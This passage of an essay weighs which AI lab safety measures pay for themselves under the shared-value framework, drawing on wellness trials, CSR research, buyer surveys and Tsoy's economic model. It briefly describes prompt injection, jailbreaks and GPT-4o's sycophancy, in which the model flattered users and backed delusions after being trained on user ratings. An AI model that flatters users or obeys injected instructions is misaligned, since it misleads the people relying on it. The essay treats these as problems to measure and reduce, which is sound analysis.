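Porter and Kramer replied only that the "old strategy models" capture the reality of competition. That does little to reconcile those models with the promise to reshape capitalism, but they fit well with the shared-value framework for the sorting test, because the five forces help explain how much of a measure's benefit the lab keeps.

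Suppose a safety measure reduces errors, and that this is worth $10 million a year to a hospital chain. A lab with no serious competitors could charge the chain most of that. If the chain can easily switch to another lab, it will get the improvement for little or nothing. The same measure could therefore be profitable at one lab and lose money at another, or stop being profitable when a new competitor arrives.

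The critics also described shared value as "go-it-alone" projects and preferred schemes whose rules apply to every participating company. This description was not quite fair in 2014, since the 2011 article had said that competitors may need to work together on conditions that affect them all. It became less fair when *The Ecosystem of Shared Value* (Kramer and Pfitzer, 2016) described how companies could work with governments, charities and rivals.

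One of their cases is Yara, a Norwegian fertiliser company that struggled to reach small farmers in Tanzania. Corruption held up its ships in port, the roads were poor, farmers couldn't borrow, and a ban on exporting key crops kept the market small. Yara helped bring together 68 organisations to build a $3.4 billion farming corridor. The government ended the export ban and modernised the port. Yara invested $60 million, and its sales in the region rose by 50 percent.

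Such coalitions are slow to build. Nine chocolate companies that joined forces to help cocoa farmers in West Africa spent two years agreeing on their goals and how to measure them. Kramer and Pfitzer also disclose that some of the companies in their article were clients of FSG, where both worked. Still, the cases show that a company doesn't have to create shared value alone. But Yara and Walmart both stood to gain from the coalitions they started, so the cases don't help with a problem that companies can only lose money by solving.

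In *The One-Trick Pony Approach* (2013), the business ethicist Thomas Beschorner objected that Porter and Kramer see companies only as calculators of benefit, a view he called "both normatively inadequate and empirically wrong".

The empirical part of the criticism affects what the sorting test can predict. Johnson & Johnson's health programme gave Porter and Kramer one of their few figures for a financial return. Yet Trellis quotes Patrick McCrummen, one of the company's communications directors, as saying that it "doesn't subscribe to the Michael Porter idea of shared value" and does many things to help people and build trust without looking for a measurable return. A spokesman has an interest in saying this, but if companies sometimes act on conviction, the test will miss some measures that last, because it identifies only those that self-interest alone would sustain. For example, a lab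 may go on paying for an unprofitable filter because its founders believe in it.

The normative part matters more for safety measures that lose money, because a manager who only counts benefits to the company will never find a reason to accept a loss, even when the company plainly ought to.

### Adding ethics to shared value

De los Reyes, Scholz and Smith (2017), in *Beyond the "Win-Win"*, tried to repair the framework. They keep shared value for cases where the company and society both gain. Where one gains and the other loses, they want managers to use an ethical framework instead. They call the combination CSV+.

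Scholz and Smith explain the method in INSEAD Knowledge's *Identifying Social Norms Makes for Better Business*. A manager who can't find a win-win first looks for an existing norm in the relevant business community. The norm deserves to be followed if it is well established and if members can influence it and are free to leave the community. It must also respect basic human rights, such as those in the Universal Declaration. For example, a timber company can follow the Forest Stewardship Council's principles, which the industry widely accepts even though they have no legal force.

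Sometimes no suitable norm exists, or the old one no longer fits. Drug companies had long assumed they could charge monopoly prices for patented medicines to recover the cost of research, but this practice came under heavy attack when HIV spread through poor countries. In such cases, Scholz and Smith want companies to help make a new norm. One company can start the process, as the pharmacy chain CVS did when it stopped selling cigarettes in 2014, but companies more often act together.

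In 2013 the Rana Plaza garment factory in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,000 workers. European clothing brands responded with a safety accord that involved unions and charities and exposed the brands to more legal liability. American brands set up a separate alliance run by the industry.

An AI lab could apply CSV+ fairly easily to some of its safety measures. It would judge error training as a business opportunity, and it would run the bioweapon filter because helping with mass murder violates one of the most basic norms. Deciding how long to test a model before release would be harder, since a norm that suited last year's models might be useless for this year's, and the labs would have to keep revising it.

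Rana Plaza is a discouraging precedent because the brands agreed on their new norms only after the workers had died, and waiting that long could be far too late with a tail risk.

Another problem is that the conditions for a legitimate norm protect only the members of the community that follows it. Labs could agree on a testing standard that every lab had helped write and was free to leave, even though the people who would suffer in a catastrophe had no say in it and no way to opt out. Scholz and Smith partly allow for this, since they think norms have a stronger claim to legitimacy when outsiders help make them, though an industry acting alone may reach agreement more easily.

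Lee, in *The Limits of Consequential Reasoning in Shared Value Creation*, arrives at a similar proposal from a different starting point. Lee argues that managers should reason partly from norms because their knowledge and ability to work out consequences are limited. This approach suits catastrophic risks especially well, because their probability is so hard to estimate. A lab that follows a fixed testing rule doesn't have to estimate that probability before every release, although whoever writes the rule still has to make some judgement about the risk.

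CSV+ can give a lab a reason to run a measure that loses money, but it doesn't reduce the loss. A lab that adopts the fraud filter on ethical grounds still loses 20 a year, while a competitor that ignores the norm avoids that loss.

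## Did shared value pay in other industries?

Porter and Kramer believed that every company has opportunities to do good at a profit. Researchers have spent decades testing similar claims about employee health, pollution and corporate responsibility in general. None of that work concerns AI, but it gives a lab some idea of how many of its safety measures are likely to pay.

### The wellness trials

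Porter and Kramer credited Johnson & Johnson's staff health programmes with saving $2.71 for every dollar spent. Berry, Mirabito and Baun had given the same figure a month earlier in *What's the Hard Return on Employee Wellness Programs?* (2010), and reported that the company's own leaders had estimated the savings. The staff did become healthier. The proportion who smoked had fallen by more than two thirds since 1995, though smoking was also declining among Americans as a whole.

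At the time, a return of $2.71 per dollar looked ordinary. *Workplace wellness programs can generate savings* (Baicker, Cutler and Song, 2010) pooled earlier studies and found that each dollar spent on wellness cut medical costs by about $3.27 and absence costs by about $2.73. But many of those studies had no good control group, as the three economists acknowledged. Two large experiments with good control groups have since followed, and Baicker and Song ran one of them.

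The other took place at the University of Illinois. In *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, Jones, Molitor and Reif report that they invited 12,459 employees to join the study in 2016 and recruited 4,834. They randomly assigned 3,300 to a group with access to a new wellness programme and the other 1,534 to a control group without it. The programme offered a health check, a questionnaire about habits, and classes on subjects such as exercise and stress. Employees could attend during paid working hours, and those who completed the full two years earned between $50 and $650.

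After one year, the researchers found no significant effect on 40 of the 42 outcomes they examined, including medical spending, sick leave, promotions and gym visits. Employees in the programme group were more likely to have had a health check, which was part of the programme, and to believe that management cared about their health. That belief had faded by the second year, and there was still no sign of savings after 30 months. *Effects of a Workplace Wellness Program on Employee Health*, by Reif, Chan and colleagues, found no significant improvement in the same employees' blood pressure, cholesterol or other clinical measures after two years. However, 92 percent of the programme group had a regular doctor, compared with 86 percent of the control group.

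*Effect of a Workplace Wellness Program on Employee Health and Economic Outcomes* (Song and Baicker, 2019) reports an experiment at BJ's Wholesale Club, an American chain of warehouse stores. Song and Baicker randomised whole worksites, so their results would include any effect of colleagues encouraging one another. Dietitians ran eight courses at 20 sites with 4,037 employees, while 140 sites with 28,937 employees had no programme. After 18 months, 70 percent of staff at the programme sites said they exercised regularly, against 62 percent at the comparison sites, and 69 percent said they were managing their weight, against 55 percent. There was no significant difference in the other 78 outcomes, which included all 10 clinical measures, all 38 measures of medical spending and use, and absenteeism. MedCity News reported similar results after three years, when 25 sites had received the programme.

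### Why participants look like proof

The Illinois experiment also shows how earlier studies could have gone wrong. Many compared employees who joined a programme with employees who didn't. Jones and colleagues made the same comparison within their programme group and found that participants' medical bills were about $138 a month lower. A manager seeing this would conclude that the programme saved over $1,600 a year per participant.

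But in the year before the programme began, the participants had already cost $1,384 less than the employees who later stayed away. Adjusting for the differences that the researchers could measure still left an apparent saving of $104 a month. The random draw avoids this problem because it creates two groups of similar people, with about the same share in each who like going to the gym. When the researchers compared those groups, they detected no saving.

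The same pattern appeared in a local running event. Programme participants were about 6 percentage points more likely than non-participants to run in it, but the experiment found that the programme had no effect on who ran, so the gap arose because the programme attracted people who were already runners.

Harvard Gazette's *Workplace wellness programs yield unimpressive results in short term* (2019) notes that firms which choose to have a programme may also employ more health-conscious people to begin with. HealthWorks Collective puts a later estimate of Johnson & Johnson's return at $1.88 to $3.92 per dollar. That estimate compares the company with its peers, so it doesn't depend on which employees joined the programme, but it can't fully separate the programme's effect from other differences between the companies.

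Johnson & Johnson may still have saved money. The Illinois results make medical savings above $2.61 per dollar very unlikely for that programme in its first year, but they are compatible with it breaking even. Johnson & Johnson's programme had also been running since 1979, and more than 80 percent of its staff completed the health questionnaire, partly because doing so could take $500 off their insurance. The University of St.Gallen's *Workplace health initiatives do little to reduce sick leave* describes a more recent review, which combined 23 studies and estimated an average return of 1.92 euros per euro, with a high degree of uncertainty. Measures against stress and mental illness did best. So some wellness programmes probably pay for themselves, but another company can't safely assume it would get back $2.71 per dollar.

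Jones and colleagues point out that a programme could make money without improving anyone's health, by attracting or keeping enough healthy workers to lower the employer's medical bills. At Illinois, the share of such workers would have had to rise by 4.3 percentage points to cover the programme's cost. The researchers could rule out an effect that large on retention, but they couldn't test the effect on recruitment. In the formula, this kind of gain would count towards *r*, the employer's benefit, but *s* would fall because other employers would lose the same healthy workers. The company's accounts would look like shared value even though the programme had only moved workers between employers.

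An AI lab could make the participant mistake by comparing customers who turn on an optional safety tool with those who don't. Careful customers would be more likely to turn it on, and they would probably have fewer problems even without it. The lab could measure the tool's effect better by offering it to a random half of its customers, which would cost far less than a wellness trial costs an employer.

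### The Porter hypothesis

Porter had made a similar claim about pollution in 1991. He saw pollution as a sign that a company was wasting materials or energy, and he thought strict but well-designed environmental rules could push companies to find improvements. Economists call this the Porter hypothesis and distinguish two main forms. In the weak form, stricter rules lead companies to innovate. In the strong form, those innovations are worth more to the companies than the cost of complying.

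The weak form can be true even when the strong form is false. For example, a factory that has to halve its emissions may invent a much cheaper filter than expected and still lose money on it.

The environmental economists Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney disputed the strong form in *Tightening Environmental Standards* (1995). They argued, as King and Pucker later did about win-wins, that if cutting pollution saved money, companies would already be doing it. They accepted that managers sometimes overlook savings, but American data suggested that such savings came to less than 2 percent of what the country spent on environmental protection. Managers at several companies that Porter had held up as successes told them that a particular rule had sometimes paid for itself, but that environmental regulation as a whole was a significant net cost.

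In the same year, Porter and Claas van der Linde answered that real managers have limited time and information, so a rule can draw their attention to waste they hadn't noticed. This is plausible for some companies at some times. The disagreement is about how much unnoticed waste companies have.

In 2011 Porter and Kramer saw "a growing consensus" that companies could often make major environmental improvements at little extra cost, or even save money. Dow Chemical, for example, cut fresh water use at its largest site by a billion gallons and saved $4 million. Reviews of the research have found weaker support. Ambec, Cohen and colleagues (2013) found conflicting evidence, with better support for the claim that environmental regulation spurs innovation (the weak form of the Porter hypothesis) than for the claim that it improves business performance (the strong form). Cohen and Tubb (2018) combined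 103 publications on how environmental regulation affects competitiveness. The most common result was no significant effect, and positive effects were more likely for whole regions and countries than for individual firms.

Company closures could explain that last pattern. The OECD, which also considers the evidence inconclusive, notes that a new rule can drive out firms that are unable to cope and shift production towards more productive ones. This raises average productivity without benefiting the firms that closed.

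The weak form is still encouraging for AI safety, because labs that had to run fraud filters would probably find cheaper ways to run them. But in the invented fraud filter example, the lab would have to cut the filter's cost by two thirds to break even.

### Do responsible companies earn more?

A much larger body of research compares companies' social performance with their profits or share prices. Marc Orlitzky, Frank Schmidt and Sara Rynes combined 52 such studies in 2003 and found that more responsible companies tended to do better financially. Joshua Margolis, Hillary Anger Elfenbein and James Walsh combined 251 studies in *Does It Pay to Be Good... and Does It Matter?* (2009) and found only a small link. The average correlation was 0.13, which accounts for less than 2 percent of the differences in financial performance between companies.

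That small link may run from profit to responsibility, the opposite of what Porter and Kramer argue, because profitable companies can afford more good works. Margolis and his colleagues found that past profits predicted later responsibility at least as well as responsibility predicted later profits. The link was among the strongest in studies of publicly revealed misconduct, so a lab might reasonably conclude that it has more to lose from a scandal than to gain from a good record.

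Porter and Kramer recommend only projects close to a company's business, so they could fairly object that these studies lump together charity, pollution, treatment of staff and much else. But narrowing the question hasn't produced a much stronger result. *Creating shared value* (Menghwar and Daood, 2021), a review of the research, cites a 2020 meta-analysis as showing that even strategic CSR is only weakly related to financial performance.

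For a while, Mozaffar Khan, George Serafeim and Aaron Yoon (2016) seemed to have found a link with stock returns that other studies had missed. They used a list for each industry to separate "material" issues, meaning those likely to affect its companies' finances, from the rest. Fuel use, for example, is material to an airline but hardly matters to a bank. They found that companies with good ratings on material issues went on to earn higher stock returns than companies with poor ones, but that good ratings on immaterial issues brought no such advantage. This was close to what Porter and Kramer's method of sorting social issues would predict.

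Luca Berchicci and Andrew King (of King and Pucker) re-examined the result in 2022. A study like this involves many decisions, such as how to turn ratings into a score and which other features of a company to adjust for. Berchicci and King tried a wide range of reasonable alternatives and found that the original result depended heavily on which choices were made. They concluded that it was probably a statistical artefact.

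Materiality may still matter, because stock returns can fail to show its effect. If investors already expect a project to be profitable, the share price includes the gain and later returns look normal. But the 2016 result isn't good evidence that a lab will outperform its rivals by choosing safety issues close to its business.

### Research on shared value itself

Research that uses Porter and Kramer's term is less helpful than its volume suggests. Menghwar and Daood found 242 articles from the decade to 2020 and kept 49 after discarding those that were irrelevant, unclear or weak. Most of the work on what helps companies create shared value consisted of case studies, which they found fragmented. They also mention some larger studies, including one of 1,257 Belgian firms that suggested social and economic goals can reinforce each other.

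Dembek and colleagues (2016) were harsher in an earlier review. They found little consistency in how researchers defined, measured or used shared value, and called it a buzzword. Menghwar and Daood thought this unfair, because the review had started from 403 articles, many of which used the term to mean something else. They regard shared value as a modest but real addition to earlier work.

Some of the evidence is also circular. Menghwar and Daood support the claim that shared value improves both society and profits by naming Nestlé, Unilever, General Electric and Walmart and citing Porter and Kramer's 2011 article. A test of that article would need to check those cases.

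Menghwar and Daood's definition of shared value excludes any social project that brings no direct profit, so shared value pays by definition. The definition is harmless in itself, but a manager choosing a project doesn't yet know whether it will qualify. The manager needs to know how many of the projects that looked promising at the start went on to make money, and a collection of successes can't show that.

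### What a new industry can expect

Berry and colleagues' study of wellness programmes shows how such collections come about. To learn what makes a programme work, they chose ten organisations whose programmes already showed measurable results, including Johnson & Johnson, then visited them and interviewed about 300 people.

Suppose 100 companies each try a wellness programme that, on average, exactly pays for itself, and luck pushes each company's result up or down. The ten companies with the best results will all show a profit. A writer who visits those ten will conclude that wellness programmes are profitable, and may notice that all ten have committed leaders and good communication, which the other 90 may also have had.

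Labs will choose their success stories in the same way. If a lab announces that a safety measure has paid for itself, the claim may well be true, but it is weak evidence that the rest of its safety spending pays off. Investors would learn more from a list of every safety measure the lab had tried, including those it dropped.

The record does give some guidance on which measures to try. Wal-Mart paid for its own fuel, so shorter truck routes reduced its costs directly. For a wellness programme to reduce costs, employees must join, change their habits, become healthier and then need less treatment. At Illinois, 56 percent of the programme group completed the first health check and questionnaire, but the programme did not get people to the gym more often, so it seems to have failed at an early step. By analogy, a lab should have more confidence in a measure that prevents refunds than in one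 meant to attract customers by improving its reputation.

Projects that depend on other companies carry an extra cost. Walmart formed a consortium to define and measure sustainable products, but according to Menghwar and Daood, the expense of reporting and auditing was one of the main reasons partners left. Target, one of those partners, later developed its own standards. A lab whose safety measure needs rivals' help to work should include the cost of organising them in *c*.

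AI labs can run experiments more easily than most companies, but experiments are poor at measuring rare, very large losses, which matter especially for safety. A few employees with enormous medical bills made the Illinois spending figures hard to interpret, so the researchers capped the highest 1 percent for some of their estimates. That is sensible for studying ordinary medical costs, but if a lab did the same with its losses from accidents and misuse, it would remove from the data the disasters that its most important safety measures are meant to prevent.

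## Which safety measures do customers pay for?

An AI lab can take the product route to shared value when the same work makes a model safer and more valuable to customers. This is most likely when the people harmed by the model's failures are its customers.

### Where safety and quality overlap

Following instructions is the clearest example of a safety measure that customers pay for. Businesses increasingly use AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, such as editing files or sending email. A company that tells an agent to tidy a database wants it to do only that. Researchers who worry about losing control of far more capable systems want much the same thing, a model that does what its operator asked and stops where the operator said to stop. This overlap between commercial demand and safety is limited, because a model that obeys everyone would also help fraudsters.

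False statements hurt whoever relies on them. Tsoy gives the example of a travel agency whose chatbot gives unqualified legal advice when a customer asks about the terms for cancelling a booking. The agency's reputation suffers, so it has a reason to prefer a model that makes fewer such mistakes.

Agents have also created a newer problem, called prompt injection. They read text their users didn't write, including web pages and incoming email, and an attacker can hide an instruction in that text, for example to forward the user's files to a stranger. An agent that follows such an instruction harms the company paying for the agent, so a lab can sell resistance to prompt injection as a security feature.

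Companies also give models their contracts, source code and customer records, and they want assurance that the lab won't leak this material or keep it for long. According to PYMNTS's *The Best Enterprise AI System Is One CFOs Are Allowed to Use* (2026), data retention terms can matter more to corporate buyers than scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Meeting this demand can make other people less safe, because a lab that deletes conversations at once can't search them later for signs of fraud.

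With all four properties, customers pay more or stay longer, so much of the benefit can reach the lab as *r*, the retained benefit. A filter against biological weapons, by contrast, mostly protects people who will never buy anything from the lab, and hardly any customer would choose a model because of it.

### What business buyers want

AI labs often say that safety sells. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Fortune that there are "synergies" between safety work and models that appeal to businesses. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's stock-market prospectus as playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Evidence from buyers is more reliable, since they have no model to sell.

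Some of the evidence comes from the risks that American listed companies disclose in their annual filings. According to the Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025), 72 percent of S&P 500 companies named AI as a material risk in 2025, up from 12 percent in 2023. The most common concern was damage to their reputation, cited by 38 percent. Forty-two companies cited the risk that consumer-facing AI might make errors or give inappropriate replies.

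Lawyers have reasons to list every conceivable risk, so listing a risk in a filing doesn't prove that a company would pay to reduce it. But these companies clearly expect to be harmed when a model they use misbehaves, even if a lab built it.

McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) reports a survey of about 500 organisations, answered by people responsible for or expert in AI governance, risk or investment. Seventy-four percent considered inaccuracy a highly relevant risk, and 72 percent said the same of cybersecurity. Nearly two thirds named security and risk concerns as the top barrier to using agents fully, well ahead of regulatory uncertainty or technical limits. Yet for almost every risk, fewer companies were working to reduce it than considered it relevant, and the gap was especially wide for personal privacy and intellectual property.

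McKinsey also found that organisations spending at least $25 million on responsible AI were far more likely to report that AI had raised their profits substantially. It concluded that such spending is "not a tax on innovation". The spending may have raised profits, but companies that earn a lot from AI can also afford to spend more on making it safe. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in another McKinsey survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, where the 92 respondents whose organisations gained most from AI were also working to reduce more of its risks. Like the early wellness studies, these surveys cannot separate cause from effect.

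Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*, surveyed 100 chief information officers for the investment firm a16z. They found that security and cost had become more important relative to accuracy and reliability when companies chose a model. One respondent explained that "for most tasks, all the models perform well enough now", so price had become much more important. In a later a16z survey, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*, more than a third of companies preferred proprietary models to open ones, partly because of data security.

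Accuracy was losing importance in May 2025, yet inaccuracy topped McKinsey's list of risks the following winter. One likely explanation is that companies were starting to use models differently. An answer that is good enough for an employee who will check it may not be good enough for an agent that will act on it.

The limits companies place on agents are better evidence of their priorities than what they say is important. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on surveys of organisations that use autonomous agents. In July 2026, 75 percent let agents make some changes to live systems without human review, or were preparing to allow it within a year. In August the figure was 56 percent. The size of the fall may be misleading, since it may partly reflect different people answering each survey, but many companies were clearly still unwilling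 to let agents make such changes without review.

In Sierra Ventures' survey of more than 100 executives, *How Are CXOs Actually Using AI in 2026?* (2026), 77 percent named software development as the area where they trusted agents most. Nobody named customer-facing or security work. Sierra Ventures, itself an investor, attributes this to the consequences of failure, since a team can usually catch and reverse a bad code change before it does damage.

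When a company withholds a job from AI agents, labs miss a potential sale. A lab whose agents were reliable enough for those jobs would gain new business instead of taking it from rivals, which would make the revenue more likely to last.

It is harder to tell how much extra buyers would pay. EY (2026) found that senior American executives were willing to accept higher overheads and slower rollouts to secure their data and govern autonomous systems. But Tinkoff and colleagues report that one in five respondents said operating costs had already limited their organisation's use of AI. A safety measure that raises the price of every request would limit that use further.

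Some of what companies spend on safety also never reaches a lab. THE Journal's *AI Adoption Rising, but Trust Gap Limits Impact* (2025) reports a survey in which 57 percent of respondents planned a moderate increase in spending on trustworthy AI and 25 percent a significant one. The main uses included hiring or training experts in ethics and compliance. A lab earns nothing when a bank hires a compliance officer to oversee the bank's chatbot, so it may have little reason to provide the safety that buyers want and pay for, even if it could do so most cheaply.

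### Who pays for safety in Tsoy's model

Tsoy's economic model explains how that can happen. A single AI provider, such as a lab, serves several client firms that compete with one another, like the travel agencies. AI lowers the clients' production costs, but it also causes accidents, and the clients bear the cost of these in fines and lost reputation. The provider bears none of it directly. Both sides can reduce accidents by collecting more safety data, meaning examples that train the AI to behave better. Events unfold in four steps:

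1. The provider decides how much safety data to collect.
2. It bargains with each client over the fee for using its AI.
3. Each client decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The clients decide how much to produce, and the market sets their prices.

At every step, each company does whatever will earn it the most, given what has already happened.

In slightly simplified notation, a client's cost for each unit it produces is

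*a* + *b* / (*k* + *p*)^*β*.

Here *a* is what a unit would cost with perfectly trained AI, and *b* is the extra cost of accidents before anyone adds safety data. The client's own data is *k*, and *p* is the provider's data, measured by how useful it is to the client. The number *β* measures how quickly accidents fall as data grows.

The provider's data is less useful than the client's because it isn't tailored to the client's business. Tsoy treats *n* of the provider's examples as equivalent to *p* = *n*^*ρ* of the client's, where *ρ* is between 0 and 1. If *ρ* is a half, 3,600 of the provider's examples are as useful as 60 of the client's.

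A client keeps adding examples until the next one would cost more than it saves. The result is Tsoy's investment formula:

*k* = max(0, *K* − *p*), where *K* = (*βbA*/*λ*)^(1/(1+*β*)).

*K* is the total amount of safety data that the client wants its AI to have. If the provider supplies less than *K*, the client adds the rest. Otherwise it adds nothing. *K* rises with *b*, the cost of accidents, and with *A*, which measures how much profit the client loses when its unit cost goes up. It falls with *λ*, the cost of collecting one more example.

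Suppose, for illustration, that *β* is 1 and *bA* is 10,000 times *λ*. Then *K* is the square root of 10,000, or 100. If the provider's data is worth 60 examples, the client adds 40. If the provider improves its data to be worth 80, the client adds only 20, and the AI is no safer. The total rises only if the provider's data alone is worth more than 100 examples.

### Why rivalry raises the clients' spending

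Competition affects safety spending through *A*. When one travel agency has fewer accidents, its costs fall and it sells more trips, with some of its new customers coming from other agencies. That part of its gain only moves business within the industry, an effect Mankiw and Whinston described as business stealing.

By Tsoy's formulas, if five clients sell products that are halfway between unrelated and identical, a saving is worth 2.3 times as much to the client that makes it as to the industry as a whole. In the example above, each client wants its AI to have 100 examples' worth of safety data, while the industry's total profit would be highest at about 65.

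The additional 35 from rivalry bring the five firms close to the best level, which is about 104 once the calculation includes what customers gain from the clients' products. If the five firms' products were much more alike, rivalry would push the firms past that level. The calculation leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to customers, which Tsoy considers in an appendix.

More competitors do not always mean more safety. As the number of clients grows, each sells less and has less to gain from lowering its costs, so *K* falls.

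### Why the provider may invest too little

The provider cares about accidents only because clients will pay more for safer AI. The provider and client divide the gain from their deal according to their bargaining power. If the client pays a flat subscription and they have equal power, the provider gets half.

By then, the provider has already paid the full cost of its safety data. As long as clients are still adding their own data, the provider's work saves them money, but they keep half of the saving. When *ρ* is one half, the provider collects only a quarter as many examples as would be best for the industry. It invests even less if it charges by usage instead of by subscription.

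The clients would gain as a group by paying the provider to do more on safety. But each client negotiates separately, over AI that the provider has already trained, so their negotiations don't lead to such a payment. In the formula for safety measures, the provider's *r* is too small because part of the benefit goes to its own customers and is counted in *s*.

Underinvestment isn't certain. The provider's work helps every client at once, so a provider with many clients may collect so much safety data that the clients stop adding any. Rivalry also makes each client willing to pay more for safety than that safety is worth to the industry, which can offset the provider's small share.

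Tsoy argues that having several providers would lower the fees without changing how much anyone invests, provided that clients can't switch freely. That condition looks realistic, because Wang and colleagues found that switching was getting harder as companies built instructions and safeguards around a particular model. If clients could switch freely, the providers would compete away all their profit from serving them.

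Some of the other assumptions are more restrictive. Tsoy assumes that AI doesn't let one client drive the others out of business, and that the penalty for too little safety data is fairly small. Tsoy also assumes that all clients are identical, but a real lab sells to hospitals, banks and games companies, which would want very different amounts of safety.

### Minimum standards, liability and catastrophes

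Tsoy also uses the model to examine regulation, including rules that set a minimum level of safety for the clients' finished products. If clients already want 100 examples' worth of data, a minimum of 80 changes nothing. A minimum of 120 makes them raise the total to 120, and the provider doesn't cut back in response.

Another kind of rule sets a minimum for the provider's own AI. Clients respond by adding less data, but the total never falls. A moderate minimum can increase the industry's total profit, because it makes the provider do work that the clients would collectively have been glad to pay for.

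Strict rules are riskier because they reduce profits, so clients may stop using AI or the provider may leave the market. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement. The finding that a mild standard does no harm depends on the model's details, since weak regulation could reduce safety in an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari with one provider and one client.

Making the provider share the clients' existing liability would not change investment in safety, because the provider would charge higher fees to cover its new costs. Adding new liability could increase investment if better training can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, it would mainly make AI less profitable and reduce the incentive to invest.

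Tsoy's model explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. It covers smaller errors, whose frequency falls predictably as safety data grows and whose cost rises steadily with use. A travel agency can count complaints about bad legal advice and estimate what a safer chatbot would save. It has no such figure for the chance that the same AI helps someone cause an epidemic, and it would bear almost none of the losses if that happened.

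### When users reward a harmful trait

The customers discussed so far wanted more safety than they were getting, but OpenAI found in April 2025 that customers can also prefer less. It updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version tended to flatter users, which researchers call sycophancy. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that it supported even delusions and destructive ideas.

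OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the mistake in unusual detail. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main score's influence, which had been limiting flattery.

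In OpenAI's usual tests before the launch, the model did well on standard sets of problems. A small group of users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to different versions of a product. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease and launched the model.

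The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had noticed a problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's test was limited by its measure of success, which was what users liked at the time. The company's first explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Someone who enjoys hearing that a reckless plan is brilliant may give the response a thumbs-up and regret the plan a month later.

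The market corrected this mistake within days because the flattery was blatant enough for users to notice and complain. A slightly flattering model might have kept its good ratings and stayed in use.

OpenAI has since promised to treat problems with personality, deception and similar issues as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. Keeping that promise may hurt the company commercially, because it would have to withhold versions of the product that users prefer. The product route gives OpenAI no reason to keep the promise, except where flattery eventually drives customers away.

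Flattery can affect which models businesses choose, as it does with individuals, even though a company that buys AI for its accountants wants correct accounts. Wang and colleagues found that companies increasingly use public rankings such as LM Arena to narrow down their choice of models. LM Arena ranks models by the votes of ordinary users, who compare two answers and pick the one they prefer. A model that pleases voters is therefore more likely to reach a company's shortlist.

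### Safety that comes with better models

A lab may also get some safety without trying, because more capable models make fewer mistakes. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens. The title is the paper's term for presenting ordinary improvements in capability as progress on safety.

The researchers gathered scores for 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. From these they calculated a single capability score for each model, which captured about 71 percent of the variation in the results. Then they checked whether the models that ranked high on capability also ranked high on safety benchmarks. A correlation of 100 percent would mean that the two rankings were identical, and a negative correlation would mean that more capable models tended to score lower on safety.

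For comparison, the general ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. A safety benchmark with a correlation that high is therefore measuring much the same thing as an ability test. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40 percent as low. Some of their results:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
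| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups of people alike | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists tricks that people use to get forbidden answers | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

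Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with general capability. The choice of measure could matter as much as the subject being measured. Two common measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy had correlations with general capability of 95.5 and 20.1 percent, because the first also rewards correct answers.

Ren and colleagues accused Google DeepMind of reporting better results on a benchmark as a gain in safety. The benchmark contains questions about social groups that the text clearly answers, which its designers included only for comparison with harder, ambiguous questions.

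These correlations don't prove that capability causes safety. A lab that can afford to train a large model can also afford more safety training, which would link the two even if neither affected the other. However, TruthfulQA scores also correlated with capability (69.7 percent) in models that hadn't yet been trained to chat, so chat training can't explain the whole link.

The study is now dated. Its models included Llama 3 and Mixtral, which labs have long since surpassed, and correlations can change when labs adopt new training methods. Ren and colleagues recommended rechecking the figures whenever that happens. For example, they found that a few older tests of resistance to misleading text mostly measured general ability by 2024, though these tests may once have measured something separate.

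The method still helps identify work that a lab would do anyway. If the next model will make fewer false statements simply because it is more capable, the lab shouldn't credit its safety budget with the whole improvement. Ren and colleagues advised safety researchers to concentrate on problems that larger models won't solve.

Customers may pay for a safety measure even if its correlation with model capability is low. In 2024, more capable models were no better at resisting jailbreaks, the tricks that users try to get forbidden answers. If the same is true of prompt injection, a related weakness, labs will have to work on it separately. That work could well pay for itself, because companies are keeping agents away from sensitive jobs partly out of concern about security.

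Sycophancy is a harder case because users may reward it, at least for a while, as the GPT-4o episode showed. In the 2024 results, it also grew worse as models became more capable.

More capable models also had more knowledge that is useful for weapons, in chemistry and cybersecurity as well as biology. A lab that only makes its models smarter will therefore increase this danger, and a customer who wants help with contracts or spreadsheets has no reason to ask the lab to reduce it. Some biologists would pay more for a model without the filter.

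## Which safety measures lower a lab's own costs?

A safety measure that customers won't pay for can still pay for itself if it prevents a loss to the lab. This is the framework's value-chain route, which Wal-Mart used to save money on packaging and fuel. An AI lab loses money when rivals copy its models, when its own agents misbehave, and when good researchers leave.

### Keeping thieves and copiers out

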